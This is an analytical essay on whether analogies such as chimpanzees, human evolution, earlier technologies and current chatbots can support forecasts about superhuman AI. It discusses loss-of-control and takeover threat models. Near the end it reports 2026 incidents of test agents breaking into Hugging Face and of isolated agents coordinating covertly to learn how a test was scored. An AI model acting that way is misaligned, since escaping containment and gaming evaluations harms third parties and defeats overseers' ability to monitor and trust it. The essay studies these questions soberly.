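People may disagree about which claim is simpler, because each side finds its own concepts natural. Christiano suggests that they then argue about whether a concept explains enough to be worth the complexity it adds. The dispute about AI is much like this. The AI Futures Project thinks we can't predict much about Mozart or a tree shrew without knowing that Mozart is more intelligent. If they are right, "no earlier technology was more intelligent than people" is a short and natural claim. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no single scale of intelligence covers different species, and that people became powerful mainly through knowledge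 and tools. If they are right, anyone who claims the exemption has to list many separate abilities and explain why each one matters, so the claim is more complicated than it sounds.

Winning this comparison removes one reason for thinking the catastrophe won't happen, but it doesn't establish that it will. Both sides still have to consider everything else they know.

### A virus and a comet

On March 3, 2020, Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" saw that cases were rising exponentially and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that most of the world, most of the time, doesn't change very quickly. They doubted that the growth would continue, even if they couldn't say exactly why. Cowen wasn't sure who was right, but was becoming more worried. The AI Futures Project uses this episode to argue that we should take uncertain dangers seriously.

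A base-rater could propose that new outbreaks fade away. A growther could answer that an outbreak fades only if each patient infects, on average, fewer than one other person. That was already part of the ordinary science of infectious disease. It explained both why earlier outbreaks had faded and the influenza pandemic of 1918, which the base-rater had to treat as an exception. The rising case numbers showed that this outbreak didn't meet the condition. The growthers could therefore exempt the virus from the record of failed outbreaks without adding anything to what doctors believed, and they were right to do so even before they knew how the pandemic would turn out.

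The AI Futures Project acknowledges that other alarms, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. Astronomers had detected cyanogen, a poisonous gas, in the comet's tail, which they expected the earth to pass through. Some newspapers reported that everyone might die, and people bought gas masks and "comet pills". Comets had been passing for thousands of years without poisoning anybody, so a worried reader had to claim that this visit was different.

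The reader could point to a real difference and a known mechanism, since cyanogen does kill people. But the exemption failed because astronomers knew that the gas in a comet's tail is too thin to deliver a dangerous dose, and because the earth had apparently passed through another comet's tail in 1861 without anyone coming to harm. To save the exemption, the reader would have had to add that this tail was far denser than others, which nobody had any reason to believe. A mechanism therefore justifies an exemption only if it is strong enough to produce the effect and was missing from the harmless cases.

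### Applying the comparison to AI

The simple claim that no machine has ever taken control away from people fits the whole history of technology. The rival claim is that no earlier machine could make plans and act on them across many kinds of task. Even people who have never worried about AI accept this, since steam engines and power stations don't make plans. Exempting advanced AI from the record therefore requires few extra assumptions, and the long history of machines staying under human control is weak evidence about systems that can plan. The worrier still has to show that such systems would seek control and could get it, as the reader in 1910 had to show that the gas was thick enough.

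The claim that AI will escape slow diffusion is harder to justify. A skeptic proposes that major technologies take decades to raise productivity. The AI Futures Project could answer that this delay occurs only when firms have to reorganize around a technology, and that AI can fit into firms as they are. The first part of this answer explains the history of electricity better than the skeptic's claim does, because it gives a cause for the delay. The second part is new, and the evidence for it varies by kind of work. It is plausible for a programmer who works alone at a computer, but doubtful for a hospital, where managers have to decide who is responsible for a machine's mistakes.

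The AI Futures Project adds that laboratories with superintelligence could use it to overcome other obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. This doesn't follow from the record of present systems, so it is an extra assumption. It would be better supported if AI systems began to get permits and approvals for their owners much faster than human lobbyists do.

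## Chimpanzees, evolution and present models as precedents for superhuman AI

People who expect an AI catastrophe often set aside the history of electricity and steamboats, but they support their own view with comparisons to chimpanzees, visiting aliens and the evolution of human beings. In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued that most of these comparisons are no better than the ones pessimists reject. He wanted people to rely on detailed arguments about AI systems instead.

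### Chimpanzees, dogs and Google Maps

Barnett collected ten analogies, most of them from well-known people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared an AI takeover to nuclear war because everybody would lose. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice to warn about machines too fast for people to stop. Barnett thinks such comparisons reveal almost nothing about how real AI systems work, but give the audience a detailed picture, as if somebody had a credible model of those systems.

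One of his main examples comes from an interview with Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI. She compared training an AI system to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when it is small but could tear your face off as an adult, however well you treated it. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, and suspects a dog would have undermined her conclusion. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows how a friendly young creature could become dangerous, but he doesn't accept that it makes this outcome likely for AI.

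In the same interview Cotra rejected a comparison between AI and Google Maps. She said that programmers wrote the code that determines what Google Maps does, and that nobody builds modern AI systems that way. Barnett agrees that Google Maps is a bad comparison, but asks pessimists to judge the comparison with chimpanzees just as strictly.

Barnett's parity argument is unusual because it argues against the chimpanzee analogy by comparing it to one his opponents already distrust, whereas Cuneo defends moral facts by comparing them to something his opponents trust. Barnett's opponents can answer him by giving a reason to reject the Google Maps analogy that doesn't also apply to the chimpanzee. Cotra's reason does rule out Google Maps, and we could accept it whatever we thought about the dangers of AI. But nobody wrote the code for a golden retriever either, so her reason doesn't favor the chimpanzee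 over the dog.

A reader offered another reason, that people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, so the golden retriever is the less representative example. Barnett replied that researchers don't breed chimpanzees for good behavior, while developers do select AI systems for it. This is a stronger argument than counting species, because breeding for good behavior makes dogs friendly, and AI training may work in a similar way. However, no dog has become more intelligent than its breeder. Neither animal is a precedent for selecting for friendliness in something that then becomes more intelligent than people.

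Pessimists also infer from chimpanzees that people could end up depending on AI, because the survival of chimpanzees now depends largely on people, who are physically weaker but more intelligent. This argument doesn't require AI to have a chimpanzee's temperament, and the golden retriever is no counterexample, since dogs depend on people too. But chimpanzees didn't build, train or test the first humans, as people do with AI before releasing it. To keep using this precedent, a pessimist has to argue on other grounds that training and testing won't give people control.

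### One point at a time

Some of Barnett's readers replied that nobody accepts every analogy. People keep the relevant ones and reject the rest, so they can consistently reject the Google Maps analogy and keep the chimpanzee one. That is true, but Barnett was asking what makes the chimpanzee analogy relevant, and these readers didn't explain that.

Others said that an analogy usually makes a single point and should be judged on that point. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and a student who objects that fields and strings differ in other ways has misunderstood the comparison. On this view, it is pointless to ask whether AI is more like an alien or a dog overall. The chimpanzee analogy is useful for correcting people who think that a well-treated AI will turn out kind because well-treated children usually do.

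Barnett largely agrees. He distinguishes between using an analogy to explain an idea, to evoke a picture, and as one case in a reference class. Only the last use supports a prediction, and the support is weak until someone has looked for all the relevant cases, including those that count against the prediction.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many uses of the analogy don't rely on the two technologies being similar. For example, researchers borrow the vocabulary of deterrence to describe rivalry over AI. They also learn from cases where a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they aren't evidence that AI will follow the same course. Similarly, somebody who uses the chimpanzee only as an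 illustration avoids Barnett's objection but gives no evidence that AI will be dangerous.

Barnett also complained that readers object more when he compares AI to domestic animals than when others compare it to aliens, although nobody has met an alien. One answer was that knowing a lot about dogs doesn't make AI resemble them. Another was that the alien comparison misleads people less, because it makes clear that we have no idea what to expect. Barnett replied that the word "alien" brings to mind something specific, such as the ruthless invaders in Hollywood films.

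Critics also turned the charge against Barnett. He had said that he expects AI systems to enter our society to do jobs shaped for people, learn our concepts from our writing and become friends with millions of us. A reader objected that this sounds reassuring only because it makes us think of children. Barnett said he had meant it as a description, not an argument. But he also called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, which is an inference from present systems to later ones. Nobody can observe superhuman AI, so any forecast about it has to start from some other case. Barnett can reject the comparison with chimpanzees, but if he rejected all such inferences he would have to give up his own forecast.

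### Contraception and ice cream

The comparison with evolution is more detailed than the one with chimpanzees. It is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will by default lose control of it.

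A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in whatever direction improves the model's score. Nobody chooses the weights individually, and nobody can yet confidently read a model's goals from them.

1. Natural selection favored genes that caused their carriers to leave more descendants.
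2. It produced people who wanted things that led to descendants in ancestral conditions, such as sex and sweet or fatty food.
3. Once people had the technology, they satisfied these desires in ways that no longer led to descendants, for instance with contraception and artificial sweeteners.
4. Training also selects for results. So it may produce AI systems that want things which merely went along with good results during training, and that pursue them differently once they have more power.

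Lawfare mentions the book's examples of ice cream and Doritos, which people crave although natural selection favors survival and reproduction. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book on his blog Overcoming Bias, takes its main claim to be about prediction. On this reading, someone who knew only how selection works could hardly have predicted contraception or the peacock's tail, and we are no better placed to predict what an AI system will want long after its training.

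*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals, so people can't have failed to adopt them. The post also shows how to restate the argument without assuming that evolution has goals. We can treat reproduction as the score that selection improved, in the way that training improves a model's score. People don't try to maximize that score.

Another objection is that many people do want children. *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the book's website, answers that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. People compete much harder for places at Ivy League universities than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. Most tyrants could have had thousands of children but didn't try, and birth rates are falling.

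*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* treats the same history as a success, because human intelligence enormously increased the number of human genes in the world. According to the post, if intelligent species often stopped serving their genes, we should find traces of some that grew clever and died out, such as the ruins of cities built by early relatives of the elephant. The absence of such ruins is poor evidence, because we would also expect it if human-level intelligence had evolved only once. The human population did grow, but mostly because of better food and medicine, and people who want fewer children can now prevent them. Pessimists worry about what a mind does after it gains new powers, and humans have only begun that stage.

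### What selection acts on

Quintin Pope, a researcher who put the risk of doom at about 5 percent in 2023, thinks the comparison between evolution and AI training fails because selection and gradient descent act on different things, as he explains in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Genes set up a brain that can learn, much as a developer's training code sets up an AI system that can learn. The connections between brain cells store what a person has learned, as the weights do for an AI system. Selection acts on the genes, and each generation has to start learning again, whereas gradient descent acts directly on the weights.

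Pope concludes that selection could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it for selection to reinforce. He compares this to trying to direct a plane to a particular airport by changing only the shape of its fuselage before takeoff. Language models, by contrast, learn about human values from human writing, so developers can reward them for acting on those values.

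Pope also argues that modern people are new learners who grew up with different experiences, not ancestral people in a new environment. We should therefore expect them to differ more from their ancestors than one trained AI system differs between the laboratory and the outside world. In his account, people develop a taste for ice cream because they eat it, inherited circuits in the brain reward them, and they want more. He takes the lesson for developers to be that they should not reward AI systems for bad actions. He grants that this isn't easy, because the reward often comes from another learned system whose exact behavior nobody knows.

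A critic of Pope answered that developers also keep making new learners. Each generation of models is larger and learns from new data by new methods, so if small differences in upbringing turned people toward contraception, small differences in training could turn the next model toward something unwelcome. This worry is reasonable but less alarming than a trained model suddenly changing its aims, because developers can examine each new model before releasing it.

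One of Pope's examples also supports his opponents' case. The brain constantly learns to predict what a person will see next, but nobody sits in a dark room to make the predictions perfect. Pope uses this to argue that a model trained to predict text doesn't want to predict text, which counts against the fear that it would rearrange the world to make it more predictable. He later conceded that people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings. But the example also describes a learner that doesn't want what its training rewards, and it involves learning within one lifetime, which Pope considers a better precedent than evolution.

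### Landmines for hubcaps

Soares has also used evolution to predict how quickly AI will advance. He expects AI systems to become capable in many fields at once, and their good behavior to prove shallow when they do. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and its supposed precedent is the rapid rise of human civilization after millions of years of slow evolution.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes that rise to culture. Suppose a brain adjusts itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments, while natural selection takes one step. Most animals' learning is lost when they die. Once people could teach their children, even if only a ten-thousandth of their learning survived, knowledge would have accumulated about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable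 speedup available, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large model rather than millions of small ones that they then delete.

Pope illustrates the mistake with a car company whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators find that insane space clowns run the company and have fitted landmines in place of hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from this, since they can just avoid using landmines. Similarly, Pope says, if we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is missing from AI development, we should stop mentioning evolution when we forecast AI.

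Pope's critics replied that AI systems that help with AI research, or pass useful information to their successors, would play much the same role as human culture did. Pope accepts that either AI research by AI or the deliberate search for new training data could greatly speed up progress. But he thinks the change would be less abrupt, and that developers can study it beforehand in weaker systems. One reader suggested that models trained to reason at length before answering already come closer to Pope's picture of evolution, because much more happens inside the learner between corrections.

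Another objection is that if human abilities had grown gradually, and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, optimists would surely have taken it as good news, so the opposite must be bad news. A defender of Pope answered that evolution is so crude that a failure was to be expected anyway.

Both can be partly right, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that giving AI the right goals is hard, and that a process as crude as evolution would fail 99 percent of the time if it is hard and 90 percent of the time if it is easy. Evolution's failure then raises the probability that the task is hard to about 52 percent, while a success would have lowered it to about 9 percent. So "no evidence" is too strong, but the evidence is weak if evolution was very likely to fail anyway. If Pope can show that evolution is much cruder than gradient descent, its failure should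 worry us less.

### Breeding instead of evolution

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes a comparison closer to what developers do. A breeder decides which animals to keep, as a developer decides which behavior to reward. Paul Christiano has suggested the same analogy and draws a more hopeful conclusion from it. He thinks that if careful people had bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, they would quite likely have succeeded across the present range of human ability. He expects the method to fail only far beyond that range.

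A defender of the book answered with the example of the tiger. The deer it hunts can't tell orange from green, so natural selection didn't stop its fur from becoming a bright orange that people find conspicuous. A developer's tests may likewise miss some qualities of a model. Breeders also started from animals they knew well, and still produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

Another participant, who also considers AI extremely dangerous, thought this exaggerates how strange a trained model is likely to be. Gradient descent tends to find simple patterns that fit the data, and developers, unlike dog breeders, can supply billions of examples, which is how they taught models to write English. The simplest pattern in the data may still not be the one developers intended. Whether it is depends on the data and on how networks learn, so breeding and evolution cannot settle the question.

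### Good behavior in present models

Pessimists count evolution as evidence about superhuman AI, but give little weight to chatbots that mostly do as people ask. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why the helpfulness of these systems shouldn't give us hope, Soares answered with the comparison to evolution. The comparison does suggest a reason. For most of human history, people's desires led to children, so an observer could easily have concluded that people wanted descendants above all. Their use of contraception later showed that they didn't. A chatbot's helpfulness might likewise last only while conditions resemble its training.

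A principle that behavior in one setting is no evidence about behavior in another would rule out learning about AI from chimpanzees and human evolution, as well as from present models. A narrower principle is that good behavior is weak evidence of good aims when someone with quite different aims would behave the same way. Employers already view politeness in job interviews this way. The narrower principle still allows the evolution precedent, because we have seen what people did when their circumstances changed.

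Present models still provide some evidence. Employers can learn about job applicants from interviews, where some are rude, and by calling their previous colleagues. Developers can similarly put a model in unfamiliar situations, and each good result there adds to the evidence. The title of Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, raises a further difficulty. Nobody can predict what our great-grandchildren will want when they have technologies we can't imagine, yet few people conclude that having descendants will be a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that our great-grandchildren will still have human brains. That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it makes their argument depend on how different AI systems are from us, as well as on the difficulty of prediction.

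Optimists, by contrast, reject evolution as a precedent and accept present models. Pope thinks we can learn roughly nothing from evolution about how hard it is to control AI, but a lot from today's training methods, because developers will probably build later systems in similar ways. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist says that existing research doesn't help if the researchers haven't asked the right questions. The optimist asks why anyone would judge the problem by analogy with biology when they could study how neural networks work.

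Pope's reason is sound, because it depends on whether the cause of an outcome is also present in the new case. He should apply the same test to chatbots. They behave well largely because people can recognize a bad answer and train the model not to repeat it. If a superhuman system writes plans that nobody can check, that cause is weaker or absent, and by Pope's test the good behavior of chatbots is a poor guide to how that system will behave. Calling both systems "AI" doesn't make one a good precedent for the other, since a program that masters board games by playing against itself is also called "AI". Pope expects the training methods to keep working as abilities grow. Successive generations of models give some evidence about this, but so far people have mostly been able to judge the models' work.

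The incidents of 2026 may serve as new precedents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. A commenter who signs as "random developer" speculates that natural selection is starting to act on the messages agents leave for one another. People who found polite chatbots reassuring can't dismiss the attack just because later systems will be different, and pessimists who dismissed the chatbots for that reason need another reason to cite the attack. Pessimists can argue that both sides expected chatbots to be polite, but only the pessimistic view made a break-in likely. Optimists can answer that agents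 in a hacking test were already doing something close to breaking in. How surprising the attack was therefore depends on what OpenAI had trained and told the agents to do, which investigators can find out.

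## When a difference undermines one inference and not all of them

Chimpanzees, chatbots and steam engines all differ from superhuman AI. Each side in the debate treats some of these differences as decisive and others as harmless, so both need a way to tell which ones stop a past case from supporting a conclusion about superhuman AI. Nobody in the debate could accept the simplest rule, that every difference does, because then no past case could support any such conclusion.

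### The collapse argument

1. If a past case differs from a new case in any respect, it gives no support to any conclusion about the new case.
2. Every new case differs from every past case in some respect, if only in its date.
3. Therefore no past case supports any conclusion about any new case.

The conclusion is inductive skepticism. Premise 2 is hard to deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that two court cases can't be identical, since they must at least have happened at different times or places. So anyone who thinks we can learn about next winter's influenza from last winter's has to reject premise 1.

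A critic who says instead that each difference removes only part of the support must still allow that most differences remove none. Two loaves from the same oven differ in countless ways, such as weight, shape and number of crumbs. If each difference removed a tenth of the remaining support, a hundred of them would leave 0.9¹⁰⁰ of it, or about 0.003 percent. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* points out that any two things share some properties and not others, so calling them alike or unlike tells us very little.

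The usual and correct repair is to count only the relevant differences, but the critic then needs evidence about which ones are relevant.

### Where evidence of relevance comes from

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares the inference that all bismuth melts at 271°C because some samples do with the inference that all wax melts at 91°C because some samples do. The two have the same form, but only the first is safe. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties whatever their shape or origin. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, so two lumps of it may differ in composition and therefore in melting point.

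We couldn't discover this by studying the form of the two arguments. Norton says that before Lavoisier and the rise of modern chemistry, around 1800, it was hard to know which properties would be the same in every sample of a substance. Chemists learned which ones were by working with many substances, and the rule still has exceptions. Sulfur, for example, comes in several forms with different melting points.

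Evidence that a difference matters comes from experience with other cases. A pessimist who calls electricity a poor precedent because AI can make plans relies on what planning has enabled people to do. An optimist who rejects the chimpanzee precedent because developers train AI systems relies on what training has done to animals and earlier models. Both reasonably use some inductions to reject others, but then neither can also claim that we can learn nothing about AI from experience with other things.

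Treating every difference as relevant until somebody proves otherwise would set a standard that medical researchers couldn't meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on analogy, they test drugs on animals without knowing every attribute that might affect the result, and a main purpose of the tests is to catch reactions that no theory predicted. Ignoring every difference until somebody proves that it matters would be too generous. It would have made Reid's argument for life on other planets strong in 1785, because so little was known about the planets.

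Norton's account faces a regress. Chemists learned by induction the fact that makes an inference about bismuth safe, so another fact must support that induction, and so on. Norton thinks this regress is neither infinite nor demonstrably harmful, because tracing it back only means giving our reasons for believing one scientific fact after another, but he leaves open where it ends. His account may also have exceptions. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, discusses Richard Dawid's challenge that some inductions seem reasonable although no local fact supports them. If Dawid is right, a critic can't reject a precedent merely because nobody has named the fact behind it. Either way, the critic and the opponent rely on the same kind of chain, so the regress doesn't favor either.

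A relevant difference can also strengthen an inference. In 1993 the scientist McKay noted that microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica and argued that simple organisms might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is now. Ancient Mars was therefore less like Antarctica than present-day Mars is, but life there was more likely, because cold makes it harder for organisms to survive. The same can happen with unwelcome precedents for AI. Regulators were slow to act on social media, and someone might reply that AI is different because it changes faster. It does, but that would make slow regulation a bigger problem.

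### Giving the record a weight

People who argue about precedents often talk as if we had to either accept a record or throw it out. Statisticians who run medical trials have other options, because they often have results from earlier trials with slightly different patients or conditions. They may need the old results badly, for example in trials with children, where it is hard to recruit enough patients. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, review methods for using them, including the power prior, which discounts old results by a chosen amount. If θ is the unknown rate, then before the statisticians look at any new patients,

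probability of θ ∝ (probability of the old results given θ)^a × initial probability of θ

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the old results count in full. At 0 they drop out and leave only the initial probabilities, which statisticians call the initial prior. In between, the old results count for roughly *a* times as many patients as they really include. According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), the inventors of the method meant the weight to express how much the old and new data differ.

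Here is an invented example. Suppose that people have introduced 100 technologies, that 2 of them caused a disaster, and that θ is the chance that a new one will. Suppose also that we start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of the record is proportional to θ²(1 − θ)⁹⁸. Raising this to the power *a* has the same effect as having seen 2*a* disasters in 100*a* technologies, and the average value of θ is then

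(1 + 2a) / (2 + 100a)

| Weight *a* | Technologies the record counts for | Estimated chance of disaster | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 3.8% | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10% | 8.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 29 |

Halving the weight hardly changes the estimate, so a critic who says that AI is only partly like earlier technologies does little to undermine the reassuring record. The critic would have to discount the record by about nine-tenths to raise the estimate to 10 percent. Discounting also makes the estimate more uncertain, as measured by its standard deviation, and easier for new evidence to change. If twelve AI systems that everyone agreed were good precedents turned out to be harmless, someone who had given the old record a weight of 0.1 would halve their estimate from 10 to 5 percent, while someone who had given it full weight would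 lower theirs only from 2.9 to 2.6 percent.

The 50 percent in the last row comes from the uniform prior and would be the same whatever the record contained, so it doesn't support pessimism. Keynes objected to this kind of starting point in *Pure Induction* (1921), where he criticized the economist Jevons for assuming that any unexamined hypothesis is as likely to be true as false. Suppose we started instead with a prior that averaged 1 percent and counted for as much as 100 past cases. The estimate would be (1 + 2a)/(100 + 100a), which is 1.5 percent if we use the full record and 1 percent if we reject it. With this prior, rejecting the record lowers the estimate. Rejection only returns us to whatever we believed before, so it favors neither side.

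In a medical trial, statisticians can estimate how much weight to give old results from how well they fit the new patients' results. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves that the estimated weight goes to 0 as the data accumulate if there is any discrepancy between the old and new data, but doesn't go to 1 even if they agree perfectly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) finds that this holds approximately for counts of successes and failures, the kind of data in the example above.

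These results describe what happens when there is plenty of new data, so they don't support premise 1 of the collapse argument. With that much data, researchers can detect even a tiny discrepancy, and they lose little by dropping the old results. There are no data on superhuman AI yet, so nobody can estimate the weight of the record by comparing it with the target. People have to choose the weight by judgment and defend their choice.

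Several records can each have their own weight. Suppose that a pessimist adds ten occasions when a more capable species arrived somewhere, and that eight of them ended in disaster for a species already there. (These numbers are invented too.) If *b* is the weight on this second record, the estimate becomes

(1 + 2a + 8b) / (2 + 100a + 10b)

An optimist who accepts only the technologies still gets 2.9 percent, while a pessimist who accepts only the species gets 75 percent. Giving both records full weight yields about 10 percent, and giving each a weight of 0.1 yields about 15 percent. Putting species and machines into one formula is crude, but the example shows how much the result depends on the weights. The optimist and the pessimist use the same arithmetic and the same facts, so each has to explain why their own record should get a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.

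### When the record has no matching cases

A single weight treats every case in a record alike, but some cases may be much closer to the target than others. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 operations. Of 900 younger patients, 9 had complications, and of 100 older patients, 5 did. The overall rate is 1.4 percent. A second hospital expects half of its patients to be older. If age affects the risk in the same way at both hospitals, the second can use the first one's records by giving each patient the weight

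w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

which is the share of patients of that age at the second hospital divided by their share at the first. Younger patients get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and older patients get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The estimated rate is then (9 × 0.56 + 5 × 5)/1,000, or 3 percent.

Now suppose that only 2 of the 1,000 patients were older. Each of them gets a weight of 250, and one complication between them would add 25 percentage points to the estimate. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that this kind of reweighting can be unstable when data are limited. If none of the patients were older, the formula would divide by zero. Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, which requires every kind of case in the target to occur in the source too. Without it, according to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), there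 may be no consistent way to estimate the target's risk unless we make further assumptions.

Overlap matters only for variables that affect the outcome. *Mandoline* (2021) reports an experiment with 10,000 artificial data points in which the researchers added an irrelevant feature that every target case had but very few source cases did. Reweighting for it gave a worse answer than using the unadjusted source data. The date is likewise irrelevant to melting points and most operations. No past case has next year's date, so if we required overlap on every variable, we would face the collapse argument again. *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) adds that overlap becomes a very strong assumption when there are many variables. Twenty yes-or-no features already allow more than a million combinations, and few records contain an example of each.

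Pessimists about AI worry that it could make and carry out plans better than people can. No technology in the historical record could do this. If this ability affects whether people keep control, reweighting the record can't make up for the missing cases, just as the hospital can't learn about older patients from younger ones. But the chimpanzee precedent has a gap too. An optimist who thinks that training and testing affect whether people keep control can say that this precedent includes no cases of either.

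People can still draw on what *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) calls prior knowledge about a possible link. For large asteroid impacts, that link comes from physics. AI researchers could look for a similar link by testing whether systems become harder to control as they get better at planning. Present systems vary in how well they plan, so these tests would add some of the variation the historical record lacks, though they wouldn't show that any trend continues past human ability.

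### Which restrictions spare the trusted cases

Judges in common-law countries often have to restrict a precedent without overruling it. Suppose a trustee gives away property he holds for someone else, and a court orders the recipient, who paid nothing, to give it back. In a later case, the recipient has used the property as security for a loan. The court may let this recipient keep it. Lawyers call this distinguishing the earlier case. The new ruling has to mention the facts that decided the first case, add the fact of the loan, and still give the right result in the first case.

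These requirements would also allow a ruling that made an exception for recipients called Smith, since it would leave the first case unchanged. We need to ask whether the trusted case survives, which the requirements ensure, and also whether someone chose the exception just to get the result they wanted. We can ask both questions about each proposed restriction on precedents.

**Evidence of error.** The first restriction is to reject a precedent when we have positive reason to think it misleads. Vavova defends a similar rule for moral beliefs. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. The amount of fluid stays the same as it flows. The philosopher Mary Hesse says the analogy became unacceptable when physicists discovered that heat is not conserved in this way. But they had no reason to stop comparing electric current to water in a pipe. So this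 rule allows the inferences we trust, and we would accept it whatever we thought about AI.

But the rule is too weak to be the only one. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and spent years looking for musical patterns in the light that atoms emit. The real explanation, which came from quantum mechanics, was entirely different. The analogy was a poor guide even before there was evidence against it. Someone who waits for evidence that a precedent for superhuman AI is misleading may likewise find out only after relying on it.

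Other critics accept a precedent only if someone can explain how the shared features cause the outcome. But some trusted cases fail this test. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles laboratory electricity, such as its color and its crooked path. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too and proposed an experiment. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve features and the attraction. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann saw that a new compound made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and then people showed that it did.

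Knowing a mechanism still makes an inference much stronger. People had long noticed that the tides follow the moon, but Norton says the inference that the moon causes them became far more secure once Newton had a theory of gravity. A critic can reasonably give less weight to a precedent with no known mechanism, but can't reject it altogether without also rejecting Schaumann's.

Under the overlap restriction, past cases give little support to a forecast if none of them resembles the new case in some respect that we have evidence matters, and no tested theory connects them to it. Forecasts of next winter's influenza meet this requirement because doctors have seen many different strains spread among the same kinds of people. Asteroid forecasts meet it because physics connects the past cases to the new one. Statisticians rely on overlap for problems that have nothing to do with AI, so pessimists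 did not invent the requirement to rule out electricity as a precedent.

This is the best of the five restrictions, but people can abuse it by choosing the variable that suits them. A pessimist could demand overlap on planning ability, and an optimist could just as well demand it on training. Each has to show that their variable matters, using evidence from cases where it varied. For example, an optimist could compare animals bred for tameness with wild ones. We would also need to know whether selection for tameness works on something more intelligent than the breeder.

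People sensibly want more evidence when more is at stake, such as when they cross a bridge in a truck rather than step over a ditch on a plank. Chen and colleagues say that regulators worry about false positives when a company adds old data to a new drug trial, since the old data may make a useless drug look effective. Regulators still allow such data. They set a higher standard for relying on a conclusion, but they don't treat the old trials as uninformative.

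Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a disaster that costs 100. It is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. In the invented example, every row of the table is above 1 percent, so people who disagree about the weight of the record can agree about the precaution. If the disaster costs only 20, the threshold is 5 percent. Setting (1 + 2a)/(2 + 100a) equal to 0.05 gives *a* = 0.3, so someone who gives the record a weight of 0.2 should take the precaution and someone who gives it 0.5 should not. The stakes affect whether the precaution is worth taking, but not how likely the disaster is.

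High stakes can justify refusing to rely on a reassuring record that would be good enough for a smaller decision, but they can't justify ignoring the record. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022), a reply to Norton, argues that the main controversies about induction depend on value judgments about its proper standards and aims as well as on facts. If so, two people can agree on what a precedent shows and disagree about whether it is good enough, without either being irrational.

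Somebody who counts only the mistake of wrongly building AI, or only the mistake of wrongly restricting it, has chosen this restriction to fit their conclusion. Pessimists and optimists are each likely to notice only the mistake that the other side might make. A pessimist who demands strong evidence before anyone builds superhuman AI should also say how much evidence would justify a ban that might delay new medicines. An optimist who wants strong evidence before governments restrict AI should also say how much would justify going ahead.

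Finally, a critic may refuse to learn from a precedent unless somebody can turn it into a probability that others would accept. Most of what people learn from experience fails this test. Ancient Moche pots in Peru have odd marks on their necks. Potters in Peru today use similar marks to tell their pots apart when they share a kiln, so the ancient potters may have done the same. Nobody can say how probable this is, but it would be silly to ignore it. Darwin thought the analogy with breeding domestic animals made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and he used that as a reason to see how much natural selection could explain.

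The demand is much more reasonable when someone gives a number. Anyone who puts the risk from AI at 2.9 percent should say which record they used, how much weight they gave it and what they believed beforehand, because changing any of these could greatly change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly demand this of forecasters who want governments to act on their estimates. A historian who says only that earlier technologies often harmed workers before anyone protected them has made a weaker claim, and can support it with examples.
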